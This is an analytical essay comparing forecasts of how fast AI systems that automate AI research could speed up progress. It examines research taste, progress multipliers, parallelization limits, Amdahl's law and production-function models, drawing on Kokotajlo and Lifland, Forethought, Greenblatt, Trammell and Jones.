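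Measuring taste by the information gained gives a tighter limit for simple experiments. An experiment with a yes-or-no result yields the most information, one bit, when both answers are equally likely. If the chance of a yes is only 10 percent, it yields 0.47 bits on average. Choosing questions with more even odds could therefore only about double what researchers learn from such experiments.

Larger gains would have to come from asking more important questions or from understanding the results better. A training run produces thousands of measurements, and researchers probably miss much of what they could learn from them. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes the extreme case, in which a researcher with enough taste works out the next design from old experiments without running new ones. According to a reply to that argument, an AI might acquire this skill if developers trained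 it to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, far more than a human could practise on, and then corrected it with the actual results.

This seems a promising way to train one part of taste. It would help less with choosing a direction that produces results only after several years, because there are far fewer examples to learn from. Irreducible error therefore makes me doubt that every part of taste could improve a thousandfold, but I don't think it rules out a very large improvement overall.

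### Nineteen years of human research

AI systems might take a very long time to approach a high ceiling. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that humans without AI help, and with no additional computing power, would need 19 years to get from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent one. They assume that each doubling of all the research effort spent so far multiplies the value of an AI's labour by the same amount. The calculation goes like this:

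1. When AI first matches the median researcher at a leading company, the total effort so far equals about 10 years of research at the 2025 pace.
2. Humans would need about 5 more years to bring AI up to the level of the best researcher. That takes the total to 15 years, which is 1.5 times as much.
3. The superintelligent AI researcher is two more gaps of the same size above the best human, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, or 2.25.
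4. Multiplying 15 by 2.25 gives 33.75 years, which is 18.75 more than the 15 already done.

If *S* is the effort at the first step and *t* is the time needed for the second, the general formula is

(*S* + *t*) × [((*S* + *t*)/*S*)² − 1].

The result depends heavily on *t*, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80 percent range of 1 to 25 years. A *t* of 1 gives 2.3 years, 10 gives 60, and 25 gives about 390, which is why their published range, from 2.3 to 380 years, is so wide. The 10 years of earlier effort is also a quick estimate. Using 5 instead would give 30 years, and using 20 would give 14. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a combined estimate of 11.5 years.

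If AI does the research and its speed multiplier rises exponentially from 25 to 250 along the way, work that would take humans 19 years would take about 0.3 years, which matches the forecast's published median.

The 19 years imply that *r* is about 4, meaning each doubling of total effort doubles the value of an AI's labour four times. Tom Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022, and Kokotajlo and Lifland report that he has since lowered it to 1.2. He mainly measures how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match older ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses much of the value of abilities that the older algorithms could never have reached, and they give chess as an example. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for new abilities, but they don't think that is enough.

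The table shows how much this disagreement matters. It keeps their assumption that the median and the best researcher differ by a factor of about 5, and uses the same rise in the multiplier.

| Value of *r* | Years for humans alone | Years with AI doing the research |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 200 | 3.2 |

Even the lowest value of *r* gives just over three years, if the multipliers of 25 and 250 are right. The next step, from the superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence, is far more uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it would take 95 human years, with an 80 percent range from 2.4 years to a million. They think the top of the range is probably too high but accept that progress could slow dramatically if computing power stayed fixed.

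### When better taste produces still better taste

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduces the AI Futures Project's later model, says the fastest scenarios usually involve a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone is enough to keep research accelerating.

If computing power stays fixed and only taste improves, software efficiency *S* grows at a rate proportional to

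*S*^(1 + *m* − *β*),

where *m* is the exponent for taste and *β* is the exponent for difficulty. When the two are equal, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When *m* is larger, the gains in taste sustain themselves, as they do in 38 percent of the simulations. In the median case, where *m* is 0.248 and *β* is 0.315, they narrowly fail to.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a broader version of this comparison that counts all AI research labour, including the extra copies of an AI a company can run when its software becomes more efficient. Forethought finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has been growing, which suggests the feedback loop would be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

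AI systems could still get very far even if the gains don't sustain themselves. Ten doublings of taste make a thousandfold improvement. The table shows how long they take, in multiples of the time the first doubling takes.

| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 (the 2025 forecast) | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.2 (the later model's median case) | 27 |

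Forethought estimates that software efficiency has recently doubled about every six months. In the AI Futures Project's median case, taste doubles once for every four doublings of efficiency, so one doubling of taste would take two years at that pace. At a multiplier of 25, the first doubling would take very roughly a month. Ten doublings would then take about three months in the first row and just over two years in the last. These times are probably too short, because the six-month figure comes from a period when companies were also adding staff and chips, and because research will have become harder by then.

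Software efficiency may also reach a limit before taste has doubled ten times, a thousandfold gain that would need about a trillionfold gain in efficiency. Davidson's model allows that much by default. Epoch AI's GATE, a model of how AI might automate the economy, has a default limit of 10,000 times today's efficiency, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low. With the same exponent of 0.248, a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency makes taste only about 10 times better. Both limits are measured from today's software, so AI systems would use up some of the gain just reaching the best human's level. If GATE's limit is right and computing power stays fixed, even the 2025 forecast's tenfold lead over the best human is probably out of reach.

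*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds another constraint, the "generation time", which is how long AI systems need to design, train and start using their successors. In a model where each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, the doublings eventually take days and then seconds. A company can't train a new system in a few seconds, so the doublings have to stop getting shorter once the generation time can't shrink any further. If every doubling of taste took at least a month, the ten doublings in the first row would take at least ten months instead of about three. The slower cases would hardly change, because their doublings already take a month or longer.

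In the median case, taste falls just short of sustaining exponential growth, and other improvements could make up the difference. The two exponents differ by only 0.067, so growth would be exponential if each tenfold gain in software efficiency also let a company run 17 percent more experiments on the same chips. With a larger increase, each doubling would be faster than the last.

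## What faster thinking and many copies add

An AI with no better research taste than the best human researcher could still speed up a company's research, because it could think faster and the company could run many copies of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland project that in 2027 the leading AI company will have as much computing power as 10 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. They estimate that 5 percent of that power could run 200,000 copies of an AI researcher at once. They count these copies as equivalent to 50,000 researchers, each working 30 times as fast as the best human. Fifty thousand researchers is about 30 times the research staff they expect the company to have.

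Thirty times as many researchers working thirty times as fast do 900 times as much work, but with no extra chips for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached their multiplier of 25 for this laboratory by comparing three estimates:

| Method | Estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying a list of separate speed-ups | 417 | 130 to 1,900 |
| Polls about computing power, followed by a chain of adjustments | 26 | 8 to 139 |
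| Interviews about fast copies of every employee, adjusted upward | 24 | 5 to 112 |

They rejected 417 because it felt too high, and settled on 25 because they trusted the other two methods more.

### Multiplying separate speed-ups

The list starts from the fivefold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from superhuman coders. They then guess how much more AI researchers would add:

- moving chips quickly to the most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times)
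- finding flaws in experiments beforehand and stopping failed ones early (1.5 to 3)
- running smaller experiments where possible (1.5 to 3)
- designing experiments that test more at once (1.1 to 1.5)
- choosing better experiments by thinking about them more (2 to 8)
- choosing better experiments through greater skill (1.5 to 5)
- losing some speed to shared blind spots (0.3 to 1).

The middle values of these ranges multiply to about 74, and five times that is about 370, which is close to the published 417.

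Some of the gains probably overlap. If AI researchers remove every bug before an experiment starts, they save nothing by spotting a bug an hour into the run. The starting figure of 5 also already includes gains from moving chips between projects and from running smaller experiments, so the list counts only what AI researchers would add to those gains, which is hard to judge. Because the factors are multiplied together, small errors compound quickly. If each of the seven factors were 1.5 times too high, the total would be about 17 times too high, and the corrected total would be about 24 instead of 417.

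### Thirty times the speed on the same chips

The poll-based estimate starts with a simpler laboratory, where each employee is replaced by a digital copy that works 30 times as fast. The copies share the same chips, so each has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of its own working time as the employee had. The question is how much this slows them down.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had two informal polls on how computing power affects research speed. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, about a quarter of respondents said that ten times as much computing power would make their research less than 20 percent faster, and 37 percent said it would more than double their speed. Six AI safety researchers answered the other poll, on the messaging service Slack, which also covered working with a tenth of their current computing power. Their median estimate was that this would slow them to 60 percent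 of their current speed.

Researchers at leading AI companies probably depend on chips more than the people in either poll, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60 percent to 40 percent. This adjustment is a guess. They then extended it from a tenth of the computing power to a thirtieth by assuming that each tenfold cut has the same proportional effect:

0.4^(log 30 / log 10) = 0.4^1.48 ≈ 0.26.

They give the result as 0.22, which seems to be an arithmetic slip for 0.26. Multiplying 0.22 by the thirtyfold speed gives their figure of about 7, while 0.26 would give 7.7.

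They then make three more adjustments:

1. **More copies.** Thirty times as many researchers could watch experiments as they run, check designs more carefully and pursue work that needs few chips, such as theory. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this makes progress 3 times as fast, with a range of 1.5 to 6.
2. **Better staff.** Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher adds a factor of 2.5, which comes from their survey of eight people at AI companies.
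3. **Less diversity.** Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that the copies' shared blind spots multiply progress by between about 0.25 and 0.95, and the middle of that range is about 0.5.

The product is 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5, or about 26. Only the polls on computing power and the survey behind the 2.5 involved asking anyone else.

The guess of 40 percent matters a lot. The table keeps the other factors the same and uses the corrected arithmetic.

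| Speed with a tenth of the computing power | Gain from thinking 30 times as fast | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent (lowest Slack answer) | 2.8 | 10 |
| 40 percent (forecasters' guess) | 7.7 | 28 |
| 60 percent (Slack median) | 14 | 52 |

The Slack answers also cast doubt on the assumption that every tenfold cut in computing power slows research by the same factor. If it did, people who would work at 60 percent speed with a tenth of the chips should work 1.7 times as fast with ten times as many, but their median answer was 1.18 times. Computing power may therefore matter more as it becomes scarcer, in which case having a thirtieth as much would slow researchers down more than the formula predicts.

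On the other hand, the estimate may be too low because it left out that AI systems don't sleep. An AI that works 30 times as fast as a person during office hours does 60 to 100 times as much in a week. Kokotajlo and Lifland noticed this afterwards. Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10, but Kokotajlo would keep it, partly because he didn't want to extrapolate the polls any further.

### Why the two lower estimates agree

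The interview-based estimate starts from the March 2024 interviews with five researchers, whose answers averaged about a fivefold speed-up in overall AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this to 10 because the multiplier measures only progress from better software, which is about half of overall progress. They then multiply by the same 2.5 for better staff and get 24 after rounding.

They were surprised that this came so close to the 26 from the polls. But both estimates use the same factor of 2.5, so an error in it can't make them disagree. With the alternative factor of 5.2, both would be around 50 and match just as well.

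Without the factor of 2.5, both methods give about 10. This part of the agreement is more meaningful, because different people answered the polls and the interviews. But it depends on treating diversity differently in the two calculations. The poll-based estimate is halved to account for shared blind spots, while the interview-based estimate is not. The interviewees imagined copies of every employee, which would preserve the variety of the staff. A laboratory with copies of a single AI would lack that variety, so the interview-based estimate should be halved too, which lowers it from 24 to about 12.

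Under the same assumptions, the estimates therefore differ by about a factor of two. That is a small gap for such rough methods, and both point to a speed-up of tens of times rather than hundreds. But the near-identical results are no reason to think 25 is precise.

### What five researchers expected

The interviews come from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In the imagined company, each employee's 30 copies had the same skills as the original and thought 30 times as fast. They ran on extra chips, so they took no computing power away from experiments. Computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

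The interviewees first considered a project they had worked on. They then considered AI progress as a whole and estimated how long the copies would take to make several years' worth of ordinary progress. The table shows their answers as speed-ups.

| Researcher | Own project | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for 3 years' progress, 2 to 2.5 for 10 years', 3 for 30 years' |
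| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 for 5 years' |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 for 60 years' |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for 3 years', about 3 for 10 years' |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 for 3 years', 5 to 10 for 10 years' |

Most of them thought waiting for experiments would be the main constraint. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more thinking wouldn't help enormously.

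They disagreed about how much more the copies could learn from the same chips. One thought that good researchers already choose experiments well, and that noisy results limit how much anyone could improve on their choices. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, so better selection could help a lot. One estimated that allocating staff and chips better would yield a gain of 5 percent, while another estimated 10 to 100 times.

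Interviewees also disagreed about the value of small experiments. Coding time limits how many of them researchers can run, so very fast coders could test far more ideas. But a method that fails on a small model may work on a large one. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that tested it only on the smaller models could wrongly abandon it.

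Researcher 4 expected the speed-up to shrink over longer periods, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow. One reason interviewees gave was that the easy improvements would run out without more chips. Another was that a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would probably open up new work within 3 to 10 years.

If a 900-fold increase in labour raises software progress about ninefold or tenfold, progress rises roughly as the cube root of labour, since the cube root of 900 is 9.7. Forethought found the interviewees through its own professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress, so a broader group might have given lower answers.

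### A range of 2 to 32

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use the same scenario of 30 fast copies per employee. They estimate that software progress would initially go 2 to 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

They considered several estimates of the speed-up. The interviews gave a factor of 10 when people judged the total directly and 28 when they judged each source of speed-up separately. Kokotajlo and Lifland's polls gave 21 before adjustments for better staff and lost diversity, and a simple economic formula gave 15. Their own median estimate is lower than all of these, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements by the time AI can do all the research.

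This reason doesn't apply to the progress multiplier, which compares the AI laboratory with unaided humans who face equally hard problems. Davidson and Houlden compare it with the pace of a period when the problems were easier. The AI systems they consider are also only as good as the company's average researcher. Multiplying by 2.5 for better staff would raise their median to 20 and their range to between 5 and 80, so their view is quite close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

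In the simulation, a company that starts twice as fast goes through every later stage twice as fast. An error in the estimate of its starting speed therefore carries through the whole forecast.

### Why speed is worth more than copies

The economic formula separates the gain from faster thinking from the gain from extra copies. It assumes that progress rises as the square root of effective labour when computing power stays fixed. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies effective labour by 30, but running 30 times as many copies multiplies it by only 30^0.6, or 7.7, because some of their work overlaps. Taking square roots gives these results, shown next to Kokotajlo and Lifland's:

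| | 30 times the speed | 30 times the copies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden's formula | 5.5 | 2.8 | 15 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's polls and guesses | 7 | 3 | 21 |

Speed is worth more than extra copies because one researcher who works 30 times faster can do everything that 30 slower copies can do in the same time, and can also use each answer when starting on the next problem. Thirty copies that start together can't use each other's results until those results exist, and they may all have the same idea.

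Larger teams also spend more time coordinating. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Brooks's law, a rule about software projects, to teams of people and AI systems. Under this law, communication work grows with the square of the team's size, because each new member may need to talk to everyone else. A team of 10 has 45 possible pairs, and a team of 300 has 44,850. One of Forethought's interviewees worried that extra workers would mostly create more work for each other, such as code to review.

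Some of this should be easier for AI systems. New copies can start with all the information the others have, and they can share complete records of their experiments. Another interviewee thought that solving the communication problems that human companies have could bring large gains.

If a company could freely trade copies for speed, it would choose speed, but hardware limits how far it can do this. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most copies to produce about 400 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, and a small number, on specialised chips, to produce up to 2,000.

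### How many researchers can work at once

The formula also assumes that more copies always help. With 30 times as many copies, progress would be 2.8 times as fast, and with a million times as many, it would be 63 times as fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding copies can't keep speeding up progress indefinitely.

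Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, distinguishes research from manufacturing. A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many robots by doing the same thing twice. But two research teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one team would have. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

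Research can be divided among workers only as far as the tools of the day allow. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the factory would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls tools like this "parallelization technology", and he counts Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example.

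In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once. Suppose current tools can use at most 100 times today's workforce. A company with 30 times as many researchers is below that limit and makes progress 2.8 times as fast. With a million times as many, it makes progress only 4 times as fast, compared with 63 times if there were no limit. Because the limit has no effect at thirtyfold, experience with modest increases wouldn't show whether it exists.

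The limit matters most for the feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software and the company can then run more of them. Forecasters usually judge whether this loop would accelerate by comparing past growth in software and in research effort. Trammell adds a further condition and describes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual prediction holds.
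- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress accelerates more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, which is why economists could leave parallelization technology out of their models. He expects a large one-time improvement when AI systems replace people, because AI systems are easier to coordinate.

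Some work will still have to happen in order. Suppose a discovery takes five training runs of a week each, and the design of each run depends on the result of the one before. Extra copies can't finish it in less than five weeks. Faster thinking shortens the gaps between runs but not the runs themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a growing population of AI researchers could do the easily divided tasks first, until additional researchers had almost nothing useful to do except wait for experiments.

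Large numbers of AI systems doing research could still be useful. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or even millions of them would have a negligible effect on progress, and Trammell expects automation to speed up research greatly. His argument is mainly about how long the acceleration can last.

A limit on parallel work is a bigger problem for some forecasts than for others. Kokotajlo and Lifland's rise from 25 to 250 doesn't depend on extra copies. Davidson and Houlden's simulation treats better software as more labour, much of it equivalent to extra copies, so the limit could considerably slow the progress they forecast.

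Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed amount of time. Researchers could then directly measure how many agents can work on the problem before additional ones start repeating each other's work, and test whether better coordination software raises that number.

### Imagining a slower company

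People find it hard to imagine a laboratory that is far faster than any existing one. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, suggest imagining a slower one first. They compare three companies that use the same total amount of computing power:

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
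| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to today's companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips multiplied by years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The differences in time represent differences in thinking speed. In a year, the slow company's staff do only a week's worth of thinking, while the automated company's staff do 50 years' worth.

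Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that the normal company would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything the slow company achieves. If so, being slower, smaller and less skilled slows a company's research at least tenfold. He argues that going from the normal company to the automated one should then speed up research by at least about ten times, and his best guess is 20 times.

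The comparison is meant to expose a possible inconsistency. Someone who thinks that the slow company would be badly handicapped, but that the automated company would gain little because it has no extra chips, needs a reason why more speed and skill stop helping just at the level of today's researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have only median researchers. To them, an ordinary human company would look much as the automated company looks to us. If the slow company really is handicapped, the aliens would be wrong to predict that the human company would gain little because chips were scarce.

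The comparison already accounts for each extra person adding less than the last. Compared with the normal company, the slow company has a fifth as many people and the automated company has 50 times as many. Greenblatt and Lifland treat these two changes as having roughly equal effects, each worth a factor of about 3.

They acknowledge other reasons why the two steps might differ. A week is an awkwardly short time for people to start and finish anything. Losing the best researchers could also hurt more than gaining thousands of equally good ones would help. A company may have balanced its spending on staff and chips, so a large change in either direction would leave it short of one or the other. Greenblatt doubts this balance matters much, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and researchers have kept making progress.

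One objection to *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* is that the scarce resource may be experiments close to the size of the largest models. These models have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments a company can run may have hardly changed. Past growth in computing power would then be weak evidence of what happens when labour grows and the number of large experiments doesn't. Greenblatt answers that AI researchers could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. He estimates that training with a thousandth of the computing power would set them back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which very fast researchers might soon recover.

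Greenblatt's guess of 20 is also cautious compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's poll-based estimate. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the AI systems have overcome their lack of diversity. Without the discount for that lack, the poll-based estimate is 52, even though it starts from thirtyfold increases in speed and copies instead of fiftyfold ones.

The slow company may look worse than it should because it has to use methods designed for a normal company. It has 625,000 chips for each employee and can't finish a normal large training run in its one week. An industry that had always had slow researchers and plentiful chips would have developed shorter training runs and automated much more of its testing. A company in that industry would probably still make slower progress than a normal one, but it is much harder to guess how much slower.

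## When experiments and other slow steps cap the gain

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the other parts allow. His rule, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any job made up of steps. If a share *f* of the work goes *k* times as fast and the rest keeps its old speed, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

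times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up nine tenths of a research project. If those parts go 10 times as fast, the project goes 5.3 times as fast, and if they go 100 times as fast, it goes 9.2 times as fast. It can never go more than 10 times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes as long as it always did.

Under the law, the 2025 forecast's multiplier of 25 is possible only if at most 4 percent of the work keeps its old speed. The limit is 0.4 percent for the forecast's multiplier of 250 and 0.05 percent for its multiplier of 2,000, which is just over a minute of a 40-hour week.

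### Newman's objection

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, uses the law to argue against Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. The forecast fits more than a century of human research into a few years, which Newman thinks is possible only if AI speeds up practically every detail of the work. Besides designing and running experiments, AI companies collect and clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs and test models for safety. Newman expects some of these activities to be hard to automate, and he says that in practice Amdahl's law often starts to matter at speed-ups as small as twofold.

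Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this objection. They imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, then under Amdahl's law, automating the other half can at most double the number of experiments. But if each experiment is also, say, three times as valuable, progress could be up to six times as fast. Amdahl's law doesn't limit this extra gain because it assumes a fixed list of tasks, and a researcher with better taste would choose different ones.

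Newman replies that research involves many activities and that overall progress isn't simply the product of progress in each, so well-chosen experiments don't make up for every other weakness. He also expects AI systems to develop good judgement about experiments well after they can carry them out.

In the discussion under his post, Greenblatt pointed out that a superhuman AI researcher is, by definition, at least as good as the best humans at the whole job, and 30 times faster. If AI speeds up everything except 1 percent of the work, the overall speedup is capped at 100 times. If the AI does that last 1 percent no better than a person but 30 times as fast, the cap rises to 3,000. Newman agreed that his use of Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. His remaining objection is about how long it would take to build such an AI, since the job may require a much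 broader range of skills than "AI researcher" suggests.

Thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run. Greenblatt imagines a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast, and expects that pure mathematics would advance more than 1,000 times as fast. Unlike mathematicians, AI researchers need experiments. To estimate how much a shortage of compute for experiments would slow AI researchers down, forecasters need a formula that treats labour and computing power as separate inputs.

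### The cap from scarce computing power

Economists call such a formula a production function. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = [*aK*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is research progress, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is effective labour, and all three equal 1 today. The weight *a* measures how much compute matters at that starting point, where 1 percent more compute raises progress by about *a* percent and 1 percent more labour raises it by about (1 − *a*) percent.

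The exponent *ρ* describes how well one input can replace the other. If *ρ* is negative, the inputs are complements, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of the other. If *ρ* is positive, they are substitutes. When *ρ* is zero, the formula becomes *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*), which is called Cobb-Douglas. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

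To find the cap, keep computing power at 1 and let labour grow without limit. If *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears. Progress then approaches

*a*^(1/*ρ*).

If *a* is one half and *ρ* is −1, for example, no amount of labour can more than double the speed of research. If *ρ* is zero or positive, there is no cap.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has a median *ρ* of −0.155, which makes labour and computing power weak complements. Suppose the cap is 20, a little above the 15 that Lifland remembered. The weight *a* is then 20^(−0.155), or 0.629. With 100 times as much effective labour, *L*^*ρ* is 0.490, and progress is

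(0.629 + 0.371 × 0.490)^(−1/0.155) ≈ 3.9.

The table extends the calculation and compares it with a Cobb-Douglas formula that has the same weights.

| Effective labour | Speed-up with a cap of 20 | Speed-up under Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 times | 6.1 | 13 |
| 10,000 times | 8.5 | 31 |
| 1 million times | 13 | 170 |
| Unlimited | 20 | unlimited |

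A company would approach the cap extremely slowly. Even a millionfold increase in effective labour would only make research 13 times faster. In the AI Futures Project's model, effective labour also grows roughly as the square root of coding labour, because parallel work overlaps, so getting 100 times the effective labour takes about 10,000 times as much coding labour.

The cap is very uncertain. The project's 90 percent range for the effect of unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201. With the same *ρ*, 100 times as much effective labour would speed up research by 1.4 times at the bottom of that range and 8.8 times at the top.

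METR's simpler model uses Cobb-Douglas. Lifland rejected it because it implies that unlimited computing power would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers. Kwa, who built METR's model, doesn't find this so implausible. He also argues that the choice hardly matters for his forecast, because the ratio of effective labour to computing power changes by only 10 to 100 times over the period it covers. The table supports this, since its columns are still fairly close at 100. They are far apart at 10,000, so the choice matters more for a forecast about superintelligent researchers.

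All of these figures hold computing power fixed. In the AI Futures Project's model, tripling experiment compute roughly doubles the cap. The model leaves out the possibility that a company with abundant labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments. In the model, the probability of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years is 43 percent. Lifland raised this to 60 percent, and the AI Futures Project says the main reasons were that omission and the possibility that AI might also speed up chip production and the wider economy.

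### Whether taste escapes the cap

Suppose that the AI researchers with 100 times the effective labour also have 10 times the taste. The AI Futures Project multiplies taste by the rate at which a company gets through experiments, so the total speed-up is 3.9 × 10, or 39. If better taste instead only lets each researcher do the work of ten, effective labour rises from 100 to 1,000 and the total speed-up is about 6. The first estimate is more than six times the second, although the AI systems and chips are the same in both cases.

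Kokotajlo and Lifland also multiplied in 2025, going from 25 to 250. Other forecasters treat all research skill as labour, so taste is constrained like everything else. Kwa (2026), in a note on researchers' productivity at Anthropic, uses a rule from Greenblatt in which research speed rises as labour to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. The last column shows how much 10 times the taste adds, with taste counted as labour in models that have no separate term for it.

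| Model | How labour affects progress | Role of taste | Gain from 10 times the taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | complement to computing power, with a cap | multiplies the result | 10 |
| Greenblatt's rule | power of 0.55 | part of labour | 3.5 |
| Davidson and Houlden | square root | part of labour | 3.2 |
| METR's simpler model | power of about 0.1 to 0.35 | part of labour | 1.2 to 2.2 |

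The argument for multiplying the gain from more labour by the gain from better taste is that many mediocre researchers can't replace one who sees which experiment matters. Hiring more of them gives the company more proposals, but it has enough chips to run only a few and still has to choose which. On this view, better taste would add its full benefit even if the company already had unlimited ordinary labour.

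The case for counting taste as labour is that people can partly make up for weaker judgement with more work. They can think longer about a design, ask colleagues to criticise it and run small tests before a large one. A laboratory with 100 times today's labour would already take these steps for every experiment, so a researcher with better taste would find fewer mistakes to correct.

Taste probably includes skills of both kinds. Extra checking seems able to replace the skill of catching a design flaw before a run starts, but much less able to replace the skill of thinking of an experiment nobody else would have. The true figure could therefore lie between 6 and 39, and the published models don't establish where.

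A shortage of chips could also limit how fast AI systems' taste improves, if they need a steady supply of new experiments to keep it up to date. Davidson expects this to cause little delay, because AI systems can pool their experience and see more results in a year than a human expert sees in a lifetime. Pooling helps them learn from every result the company has, but the number of new results still depends on how many chips the company has.

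Researchers could test these views by giving several teams the same computing budget, having AI agents do all the coding, and varying both the number of agents and the skill of whoever chooses the experiments. If taste multiplies the result, skilled choosers should keep the same proportional lead however many agents they have. If taste acts as labour, their lead should shrink as agents become plentiful. In the example above, 10 times the taste would increase the result by a factor of 2.1 with today's labour and 1.6 with 100 times as much.

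### Jones's model of returns to intelligence

Economists have studied the same problem for research in general. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into tasks that machines do and tasks that people do. He combines them with a constant-elasticity formula whose negative exponent, *θ*, plays the same role as *ρ*. A laboratory then divides a fixed budget between machines and people to make the fastest progress.

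In this model, making machines 1 percent more productive at their tasks speeds up progress by *s* percent, where *s* is the share of research spending that goes on machines. Jones uses one third, based on American and international figures, though much of that money buys buildings and materials. If machines become *λ* times as productive, progress initially goes

[1 − (1 − *λ*^(−*b*))*s*]^(−1/*b*)

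times as fast, where *b* = *θ*/(*θ* − 1).

With *θ* at −1 and *s* at one third, machines 10 times as productive speed up research by 1.7 times, and machines 100 times as productive speed it up by 2.0 times. Even infinitely productive machines speed it up by 2.25 times. The speedup from infinitely capable AI is 1.44 times if AI does only half of the machine tasks because the rest need equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators.

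Automating more human tasks has a much larger effect. The table uses the same values and assumes that machines are infinitely good at every task they do.

| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25 percent | 4 |
| 50 percent | 9 |
| 90 percent | 225 |
| 99 percent | 22,500 |

By this formula, multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 would require machines to take over at least 70, 91 and 97 percent of human research tasks, respectively. Jones concludes that the breadth of AI's abilities matters more than extreme ability at a minority of tasks.

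Although he identifies Amdahl's law with a *θ* of −1, his caps are higher than those in the opening example because his laboratory can move its budget. When machines make some tasks almost free, the laboratory spends the savings on the remaining slow tasks, which speeds them up too. If the slow tasks account for a tenth of spending, moving the budget raises the cap from 10 to 100.

An AI company can turn its payroll into chips only if it can get more chips quickly. OpenAI reportedly spent about $1 billion on research computing and $700 million on salaries in 2024. Suppose intelligence couldn't improve the value of experiments, and *θ* were −1. Unlimited intelligence would then speed up OpenAI's research by at most 2.9 times if the company could turn its payroll into chips and 1.7 times if it couldn't, both far below 25 times.

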